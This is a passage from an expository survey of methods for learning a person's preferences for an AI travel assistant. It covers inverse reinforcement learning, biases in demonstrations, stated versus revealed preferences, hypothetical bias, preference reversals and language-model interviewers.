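L = product over all recorded steps of exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

where s is the situation at that step, a is what she did, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. Here Q is the Q-value introduced earlier, and the value of a situation, on which it depends, is

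V(s) = (1 ÷ β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Suppose she can book a tight connection with a one-hour wait or, for the same price, a safe one with a three-hour wait. She misses the tight one 20% of the time. If she misses it, she can either wait six hours in all for a free seat or pay $200 for another flight and wait one hour in all. Her record shows that she booked the tight connection, missed it and paid. The analyst works backwards from the last decision, here with β = 1 and no discounting.

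| | An hour is worth $50 | An hour is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of having missed the connection | −2.03 | −0.89 |
| Probability that she books the tight connection | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Probability that she pays after missing it | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of both decisions | 0.42 | 0.15 |

If both candidates were equally likely at first, the $50 one now has a probability of 0.73. Most of the evidence comes from what she did after the connection failed, which a record of bookings alone would leave out.

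In Rust's dynamic discrete choice model, the value of −2.03 is higher than the −2.5 of paying for the new flight because she knows when she books that she may have a private reason to prefer waiting that day. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, uses −2.5 instead and treats the noise in her choices as error that she doesn't plan for. This lowers the probability that she books the tight connection only from 0.67 to 0.65, but the gap between the two models can grow over long sequences.

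Rust was maximising this kind of likelihood in the 1980s. His algorithm has an inner loop that works out the best plan for a candidate reward function and an outer loop that moves to a better candidate. Ziebart's method has the same structure. It works out the plan, predicts the feature totals, compares them with the record and adjusts the weights. When applied to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips the researchers had held back. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that an analyst can sometimes estimate a quantity without settling on one reward function, provided the quantity is the same under every function that fits the choices.

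Newer methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network and learn from recorded transitions, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the odds of each outcome. Rawat and Rust warn that sparse data make such estimates noisy and unreliable. If a traveller has only a dozen bookings, the analyst is better off using two or three features and specifying the odds.

### Past records and edits as demonstrations

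Most demonstrations today are by-products of ordinary activity, because few people set out to demonstrate anything to an assistant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes a marketing analyst who uses coupon redemptions and purchase histories to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. Google Maps used recorded trips to learn how travellers weigh travel time against hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations scored 16% to 24% higher on its measure of route quality.

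Records of when people stop are also useful. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers set the value of quitting to zero, and this fixed point let them separate how much a reader enjoys the current episode from how much she looks forward to later ones. A booking history has no such fixed point because it leaves out trips the traveller considered and dropped.

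Edits to a draft are another by-product. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) treats a correction as a choice from all the corrections a person could have made. Suppose the assistant drafts an email asking a hotel for a late check-in, and the traveller cuts three polite sentences down to one. She evidently prefers the short version enough to justify the effort of editing. Her leaving the closing paragraph unchanged is weaker evidence, because she may like it or may not have thought it worth changing. An analyst can allow for this by subtracting a penalty for each edit from the value of the edited text. DITTO, a method for adapting a language model to one person's writing, similarly treats the person's own text as better than the model's drafts.

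### Four ways to misread a demonstration

A demonstration can mislead when the analyst is wrong about which options the person had, when the person had false beliefs or limited skill, or when her role differed from the one the system will play.

| Source of bias | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice set | Trips under different rules imply different values | Record who paid and which flights she saw |
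| False beliefs | She chooses differently once she sees the odds | Ask what she expected, or show her the odds first |
| Limited skill | Her results improve with practice, or she prefers someone else's result to her own | Let her choose between finished alternatives |
| Different role | She dislikes a faithful copy of her own behaviour | Have her judge the system's behaviour from the role she will be in |

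For the choice set, suppose an hour is worth only $20 to the traveller. With her own money she would buy flight B, at $450 with a five-hour layover. On a work trip her employer pays any fare up to $700, so she books A, which has the shortest wait within the limit. This booking shows only that she prefers a shorter wait when it costs her nothing. But an observer who thinks she paid will conclude that she values an hour at $40 or more, because she turned down D, which costs $80 less than A and takes two hours longer. If the assistant makes this mistake and books A for her holiday, she is $70 worse off by her own values than with B.

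The error shows up when she pays for a trip herself. If she never makes mistakes, booking B with her own money implies that an hour is worth at most $35 to her, and no single value per hour fits both trips. Once the assistant knows about the employer's rule, it can fit the work trips by treating every fare up to $700 as free to her and removing more expensive flights from the choice set.

Freedman and colleagues give a similar example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she saw the cheaper packet will wrongly infer that she likes flashy packaging. They tested such errors in simulated grid worlds containing lava, with a simulated person who always gave the best demonstration she could. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, because the robot's plan often stayed the same. Some errors helped.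 If the person would make the same choice from the larger or the smaller set of options, the effects of assuming too many and too few cancel out on average. They would not cancel out for a traveller whose assistant always errs in the same direction, for example by assuming that she read every page of the search results.

The largest losses came when the person didn't have the best option but the robot thought she did, and she also had options the robot didn't know about. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst possible option under her true values, and so learns the opposite of what she wants. The work trip meets one of these conditions, because her employer didn't offer what she would have liked best, which was to take B and keep the $150.

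Small errors can also be harmful. In one test the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a human might on hearing the word "goal". Her best such path was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed she had rejected a path that avoided lava altogether, so it badly misjudged her values. Freedman and colleagues note that one kind of error is easy to detect: if the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, the choice set must be wrong and the robot should fall back on a safe default.

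False beliefs distort the estimate in a similar way. Suppose a tight connection costs $60 more than a safe one with a three-hour wait. A traveller who books the tight one waits one hour if she makes it and six if she misses it, which happens 20% of the time, so her average wait is two hours. If she values an hour at $50 and believes she never misses connections, she will pay the extra $60 because she expects to save two hours. An analyst who assumes she knows the odds will think she paid $60 to save one hour, and will wrongly conclude that she values an hour at $60 or more.

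Most IRL methods make this assumption, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make it implicitly. Beliefs are easier to recover when the analyst already knows the reward. In professional tennis, a server presumably wants to win, so Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025, described by Rawat and Rust) could infer what servers believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play. An assistant rarely knows its user's goal that exactly, but it can ask her when she expected to arrive.

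People who lack the skill to carry out what they prefer may seem to prefer something else. A traveller who doesn't know how to combine two separate tickets will keep booking expensive single ones, and may seem not to care about money. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, met a physical version of this problem in a driving simulator, where oversensitive steering made the recorded cars wobble. A reward function fitted to those recordings could have treated weaving as something the drivers enjoyed. The researchers smoothed the recordings, which is possible when the analyst knows which part of the behaviour comes from clumsiness.

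### Being driven by a copy of yourself

Basu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people prefer a different driving style as passengers than as drivers. Earlier work had used IRL to teach self-driving cars their owners' driving style, on the assumption that people want to be driven as they drive. The researchers recruited 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, and had each drive a 9.6-mile simulated course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights.

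In a second session, the participants rode as passengers through four test tasks, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs. In pilot tests, people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the brakes and steering, so the researchers smoothed the paths, adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, and mixed up the order. They scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections. After each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

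Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own, but the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: changing lanes with another car approaching fast, and turning left at an intersection. On a simpler lane change, several participants drove more defensively than the defensive car, and the average preference was more aggressive than their own driving.

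Participants mostly thought they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that was actually closest. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred and perceived style and 0.40 between perceived and actual style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

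The study was small, and its main test treated about 60 preferences from 15 people as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator didn't move, so passengers may have misjudged speed. Participants had only four styles to choose from, so they could show which they liked best but not what they would ideally want. Still, the explanation is plausible, because earlier research had found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control.

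A later survey partly supports this. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, then scored the answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The averages were 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car. They found no significant difference among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted AI or self-driving cars. Some of the demand for caution may therefore reflect distrust of the technology, and could fade as people get used to it.

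Basu's passengers preferred what they believed to be their own driving style, whereas the survey respondents wanted a calmer style than the one they described as their own. The results may differ because the survey respondents imagined a ride instead of taking one, or because the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues had found to be unreliable. Both results are still reasons not to copy a user's driving without asking her.

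Basu gave up demonstrations for this purpose in her later dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*. She showed people pairs of driving clips and asked which they preferred and why. In simulations and user studies, the comparisons and reasons together predicted people's preferences more accurately than comparisons alone. The same problem arises when the assistant takes over the traveller's bookings. The traveller may accept a tight connection she chose herself but be furious about one the assistant chose for her.

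### Modelling the mistakes

An analyst who can't remove an error from the data can instead include it in the model of how the person plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its simulated people divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. This rule can explain why the traveller books a 6 a.m. departure in April and pays to change it the night before.

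In the main example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she is naive about her impatience, she didn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise explain the path. For a person who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once by the long route, it gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Under a model without temptation, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the café visit was attributed to noise.

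Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to an even split, and the judges didn't know her true preference either. Other participants suggested several explanations for single episodes, such as that she was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or that she liked one doughnut shop more than another. The program also kept several explanations open, which is useful to an assistant because it can use them to decide what to ask next.

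Temptation is only one of many biases, and assuming the wrong one can be as harmful as assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they either gave the program her reward function for some tasks or assumed that she was close to optimal.

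They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned rewards into actions, then used it to infer rewards from new actions. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| What the program assumed or learned | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67% |
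| Assumed that people are noisily optimal | 80% |
| Learned the bias, starting from near-optimal planning | 86% |
| Learned the bias from tasks with known rewards | 90% |

Learning the bias helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. For a simulated person who was optimal, an exact planner reached 98%, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. Their results support learning the bias more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner fell to 9% when the person was noisy and averaged 72% over all 12 kinds of simulated person. The larger obstacle for a personal assistant is that the method used 8,000 demonstrations.

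Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an analyst would gain by knowing a person's bias exactly. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. Most of these biases could make people's values easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the analyst modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four reward functions she had, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one it was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

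The benefit can disappear if the analyst gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the results were often so poor that the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person who walks to a small nearby reward may never have considered a larger one, but she seems not to care about it. Getting the type of bias right often beat the noisy model, even when the assumed strength was wrong, and confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did little harm.

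These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose both the bias and the reward function. Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on telling whether a real person chose badly because she couldn't work out the best plan or because she had the wrong beliefs. For now, an assistant could fit two or three plausible models to the traveller's bookings, such as one where she reads every result and one where she stops after the first page. It doesn't matter which model is right if they all recommend the same flight, but if they differ, the assistant should ask her.

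### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who knows that a system is learning from her may act differently to teach it. In 2016 Mark Ho and colleagues tested this with 60 online workers, who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or costly. One condition rewarded people only for their own moves. In the other, they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. When teaching, people were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which earned nothing directly but made it clearer which colours were safe.

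*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. The robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she isn't teaching, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes she is, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is wrong if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

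A robot that takes a teacher literally provably does at least as well as one that reads lessons into ordinary behaviour. The proof assumes that the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching gets better results than ordinary behaviour when the robot is literal.

In Ho's data, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, but estimating this for each person didn't help. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still infer their goals less accurately.

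Reading demonstrations literally can also lead to mistakes. The robot in these experiments had only two options for each colour, safe or penalised. If the options had also included someone enjoying orange tiles, the robot could have misread the teachers' loops as enjoyment. An assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by telling the traveller how it will use her choices. She can then book as she normally would, without picking an absurdly expensive flight to show that she hates long layovers.

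## Asking people to state their preferences

The traveller can tell the assistant what she wants instead of booking an odd flight to make a point. Her statement can cover cases she has never met. She can say she would pay $300 to avoid a night in an airport, even if she has only ever had daytime connections. She can explain her reasons and beliefs, which, Sen and Hausman argued, choices conceal. She can also set conditions and limits, such as "pay up to $50 to save an hour, but never more than $700 in total unless my employer is paying". A dozen bookings under $700 don't show that she has such a limit, because there may have been no more expensive flight worth the money.

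Statements are also quick. With β = 1, the assistant needed about 385 comparisons to estimate the value of an hour to within $5, whereas she can name a figure in seconds. But her figure may be wrong or leave out something that matters.

### What people leave out

Suppose she tells the assistant to buy the cheapest flight. It books flight B, which saves her $150 compared with A but adds four hours of waiting that she would pay $200 to avoid, leaving her the equivalent of $50 worse off. She could have asked for the cheapest flight with a layover of at most two hours, which is A, but she may not think of adding a limit until she sees flight B. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a similar example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover.

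Stated preferences can also be too general to act on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI models with how they rated 29,347 answers. Participants had scored the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Those who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants had found strong in it. The researchers also picked text features to represent each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, participants' priorities didn't predict how they responded to these features. But most of the features were poor measures of what readers perceived, so the result doesn't prove that people misjudge their own priorities.

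Concrete requests were more useful. Answer length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature, although the survey hadn't asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. An assistant will therefore probably learn more by asking the traveller how long she would wait to save $100 than by asking how important comfort is to her.

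### Written instructions against thirteen choices

Ellis and Huang tested whether people communicate their preferences better in words or through choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed results from 267, after excluding people who wrote uninformative instructions or pasted in text. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the task.

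The participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI. Each participant's bonus depended on one randomly selected decision, made either by them or by an AI acting for them, so they had a reason to write good instructions. For each person, one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 original choices and another received the written instructions. The table shows how often the AI correctly predicted the new choices from each input.

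| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Two choices between harder pairs | About 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI was right 74% of the time when given a person's choices and 71% when given their instructions. This difference is statistically clear but amounts to only 0.4 more correct predictions out of 13. The AI got 65% right without knowing anything about the person, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Easy pairs added little because one lottery was plainly better and most people chose it. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well, at 75%.

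Most of the gap seems to exist because people have difficulty writing instructions. The AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey the necessary information. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and used the words "expected" and "value" much more often. The quality of the instructions matters, since accuracy was only 71% when another model, GPT-5.4, wrote them and made the predictions. An assistant could draft a description from the traveller's bookings and ask her to correct it.

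The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. The choices had the largest advantage among people who departed from expected utility theory, in which a person values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Under the theory, someone who prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one should still prefer the chance at the smaller prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, but many people switch to the larger one.

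The original 13 questions could reveal up to four inconsistencies of this kind. Among people with none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each additional inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but find hard to describe.

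Participants were poor at telling which method suited them. When they had to let one of the two AIs decide for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't rely on the traveller to know whether it should follow her stated preferences or her bookings.

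The researchers also gave AI models both the choices and the instructions. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects differences in how the companies train their models. For Claude, the predictions conflicted in a quarter of cases. Each question had only two options, so one of the two predictions had to be right. Predictions from the choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, which implies that they were right in about 56% of the conflicts. Claude therefore usually followed the slightly less accurate source.

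The experiment covered only lotteries, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. This favoured choices over statements, because participants had little opportunity to describe unfamiliar cases or set conditions, which are among the main strengths of statements. Nobody asked them follow-up questions either.

The design also treats people's later choices as their true preferences. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average payment" and then picks a safer lottery. The experiment counts that as a failure of the instructions, but she might look at both and stand by what she wrote. This matters most for people with inconsistent choices, for whom choices had the greatest advantage over instructions. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes their words differ from their actions. The experiment measures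 how well each method predicts choices, which is only part of what an assistant needs to know if it aims to follow a person's considered wishes.

### What people say they would pay

In that experiment, what participants wrote affected how much money they ended up with. When their answers have no consequences, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Researchers measure it by dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount people pay when the offer is real, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

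*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) combined 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) combined 87 studies and separated results by whether researchers had tried to reduce the bias.

| Source | Comparisons | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
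|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all results | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| Atozou and colleagues, no remedy | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with a remedy | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very large overstatement, up to a factor of 25 in the older collection. The median is a better guide to a typical study, so the common claim that people overstate by a factor of two or three is too pessimistic. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named an amount, and more bias for larger amounts. Their model predicts almost no bias for a stated $10 and overstatement by a factor of 2 for a stated $32.50. The studies mostly involved small sums, so this pattern may not hold for amounts as large as the price of a flight.

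Asking people to choose from a menu doesn't always remove hypothetical bias. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani and Bliemer (2021) report that the bias is often negligible in choices about health but widespread in choices about transport and consumer goods, which are closer to the traveller's. They also found variation in its size and even its direction.

If the traveller's stated $50 is too high by the median factor of 1.35, an hour is worth $37 to her, and D replaces A as the best of the four flights. But the assistant shouldn't simply divide her answer by 1.35. In about 86% of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, one group answered the hypothetical question and another made the real payment. The ratios therefore describe groups and don't show how much any one person exaggerates.

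To reduce hypothetical bias, researchers can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate ("cheap talk"), explain that the answers will affect a real decision, or ask afterwards how certain people are and discount the uncertain answers. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that all three methods reduce the bias. Penn and Hu (2023) later found strong evidence that certainty questions can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect it. Warnings can also overcorrect if the person wasn't exaggerating, and Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better when the bias is larger.

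The difference between the last two rows of the table may overstate how well the remedies work, because studies with and without them also differed in other ways. The easiest remedy for a personal assistant is to give the answer real consequences, for example by truthfully telling the traveller that it will book her next flight according to what she says.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

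Real consequences don't remove another problem, which is that people can give one ranking when they choose and the opposite when they name prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 261 male students to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. Some students played the bets for real. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a larger one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give this example:

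| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Riskier | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

Students who chose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the riskier one, a contradiction known as a preference reversal. The researchers interviewed one student who had done this repeatedly with bets for points. He could have a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points or an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He chose the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

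Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people set a price. People start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. Choosing has no such natural starting point, so the size of the prize influences it less. In a later study in Las Vegas, they found the same pattern among casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average.

A single reward function with random noise can't easily explain this, because noise alone wouldn't make the same person contradict himself in the same direction every time. The traveller might similarly choose flight A over flight B, paying $150 more to save four hours, yet say she would pay at most $100 to save them. The assistant should ask in the form closest to the decision it will make. If it will pick one flight from a list, her choice between A and B is more relevant. If it needs a spending limit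 for an automatic booking, it should ask for a price and then show her which flights that price would rule out.

### Are there preferences to report?

Slovic (1995) argued more broadly from such results, in *The construction of preference*, that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting preferences they already have. He asked in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking lead to different rankings. On this view, the traveller may have no value per hour in mind until someone asks for one, and the wording of the question partly determines her answer.

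The reversal experiments don't show that people make up all their preferences this way. The researchers matched the bets in each pair to have similar average results, so either ranking was reasonable. The traveller might pick A or D depending on how the assistant asks, but she would probably reject C however it asks. Likewise, the people in the kidney studies hardly ever changed their answers to easy cases.

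Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, then returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return also suggests that people have something fairly stable for an assistant to learn. The assistant could ask the traveller about layovers when she isn't choosing a flight, then ask again later to see whether her answer is the same.

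People probably have some stable preferences and work out others when they need them. A frequent flyer probably knows that she hates waiting in airports, but may never have considered whether she would rather wait in Frankfurt or Zurich. A good question can help her form a preference as well as report one, but it can also push her towards a particular answer.

### Systems that interview the user

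In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 interview people instead of asking them to write instructions. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model chooses each question based on earlier answers. The researchers tested three versions, in which the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. They recruited 388 people to spend five minutes stating their preferences about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

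The interviews led to better predictions than written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the researchers also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions in all three subjects, though the difference was not significant for stealing bread. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. Each method had only 20 to 30 people per subject, so the ranking of the question types is uncertain.

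For email addresses, written instructions led to slightly worse predictions than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. He probably stated the rule without thinking of universities. An interviewer that showed him the .edu address could have found the exception, just as showing the traveller flight B would reveal that she doesn't always want the cheapest flight.

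Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that also encourages people to reconsider their answers. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent move through four orchards with different owners and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system works as follows:

1. It shows the person a few varied examples and asks for a judgment and an explanation of each.
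2. It guesses the rule behind the answers, for example that the agent should stay in its own orchard.
3. It suggests other things to consider, such as picking up rubbish or taking a neighbour's apples, and lets the person revise the answers.
4. It asks about examples where its own prediction is least certain.

A language model then used the conversation to predict the person's judgments of new examples. It scored 68%, compared with 59% when it had only the initial explanations and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and the model scored 65% with the conversation and 53% with only the initial explanations. The conversation gave the model more of each person's answers, so the improvement may come from extra information as well as from reflection.

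The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on 30 labelled examples from each person. It scored 59% on respect, below the interview system, but 79% on the car dilemmas, where a short list of features described each case. The interview helped more when people disagreed about which features mattered. Participants used 12 different considerations to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set.

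Several participants said that their definition of respect changed during the conversation. They may have come to understand their values better, or the system's suggestions may have influenced them. The experiment can't show which, because participants gave the test answers after the conversation. Li and colleagues looked for such an influence in the GATE experiments. They compared the test answers of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only written instructions, and found no overall shift. That is reassuring, but changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

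People may also need information before they can answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that someone who doesn't know what lug depth is can't say how deep the lugs on her hiking boots should be. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed help with at least one. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for a technical explanation. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so they didn't test whether the answers would last.

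They then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who initially knew only some of their own preferences. Depending on the feature, customers could form a preference only when the assistant asked about it, showed an example or explained it. No model led customers to the right product more than 56% of the time in any of three product categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but 28% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. The models asked many questions but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm something they had already said.

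These results depend on simulated customers, whose rules for forming preferences are simpler than any real person's. But other work also suggests that asking questions isn't enough. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the simulated users answered every question truthfully and had at most three hidden preferences, but assistants still tended to succeed less often and need more questions as the number of preferences rose.

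Some newer systems divide the work among several models. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), one model interviews a person about their taste in images while another analyses the answers and suggests what to explore next. The system predicted people's tastes better than human judges did. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one model questions a new user and writes a profile, which a second model uses to answer the user's request. The second model may use only preferences that the user stated, with neutral defaults for everything else. This rule stops the model from inventing preferences, but the model can't fill in any that the interview missed. If the traveller never mentioned layovers and her profile contained only "prefers cheap flights", the assistant would still book flight B, so it should show her that flight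 and its five-hour wait before buying the ticket.

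## Choosing between comparisons and demonstrations on a small budget

Suppose the traveller will give the assistant ten minutes. She could book two practice trips on a mock website while the assistant watches, or she could answer thirty questions about pairs of flights. How much the assistant learns from each option depends on how far each booking or answer narrows down her preferences, how long it takes her and how often she makes mistakes.

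She rejects three flights when she books one from a list of four, but only one when she chooses between two. With unlimited answers, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations because the assistant can ask about every possible pair, but this helps little if she answers only five questions.

### Five answers of each kind

Larian and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback in a small simulated grid with two types of cell, where the reward function gives each type a weight. A simulated person who never made mistakes gave five pieces of feedback of a single kind: demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, corrections to a robot's path, or emergency stops. Demonstrations left the narrowest range of possible reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops.

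The researchers then varied the number of answers from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each setting. One demonstration left only a narrow range, and later ones changed little. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only after about 15 answers. A demonstration is so informative here because it contains many judgments, as the person chooses the best move at every cell along the path.

The experiment favours demonstrations because it counts answers rather than the time they take, and because it picks the comparisons at random. Random pairs often don't differ in anything important. In another of the researchers' simulations, where the robot had to avoid lava, random comparisons worked less well than emergency stops because two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched the lava.

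Five well-chosen comparisons, answered without error, narrowed the value of an hour from a range of $300 to less than $10, whereas booking A from the four flights leaves it anywhere between $40 and $300. To learn as much from one booking, the assistant would need to list 32 flights, each the best choice for a different part of the range, and the traveller would have to read the whole list.

### Teaching a language model with a few emails

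A person who writes an email rejects every other email she could have written. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, use this to adapt a language model to one person with fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. The person writes a few texts, or edits the model's drafts until she is happy with them.
2. A short round of training makes the model more likely to write those texts. It stops before the model memorises them.
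3. The model writes ten new drafts for each task. DITTO assumes that the person's own text is better than any of them.
4. DITTO builds pairs from these texts. In 70% of the pairs, the person's text beats a current draft. In 20%, it beats a draft from an earlier round, and in 10%, a newer draft beats an older one.
5. The model trains on the pairs, writes fresh drafts and repeats the process.

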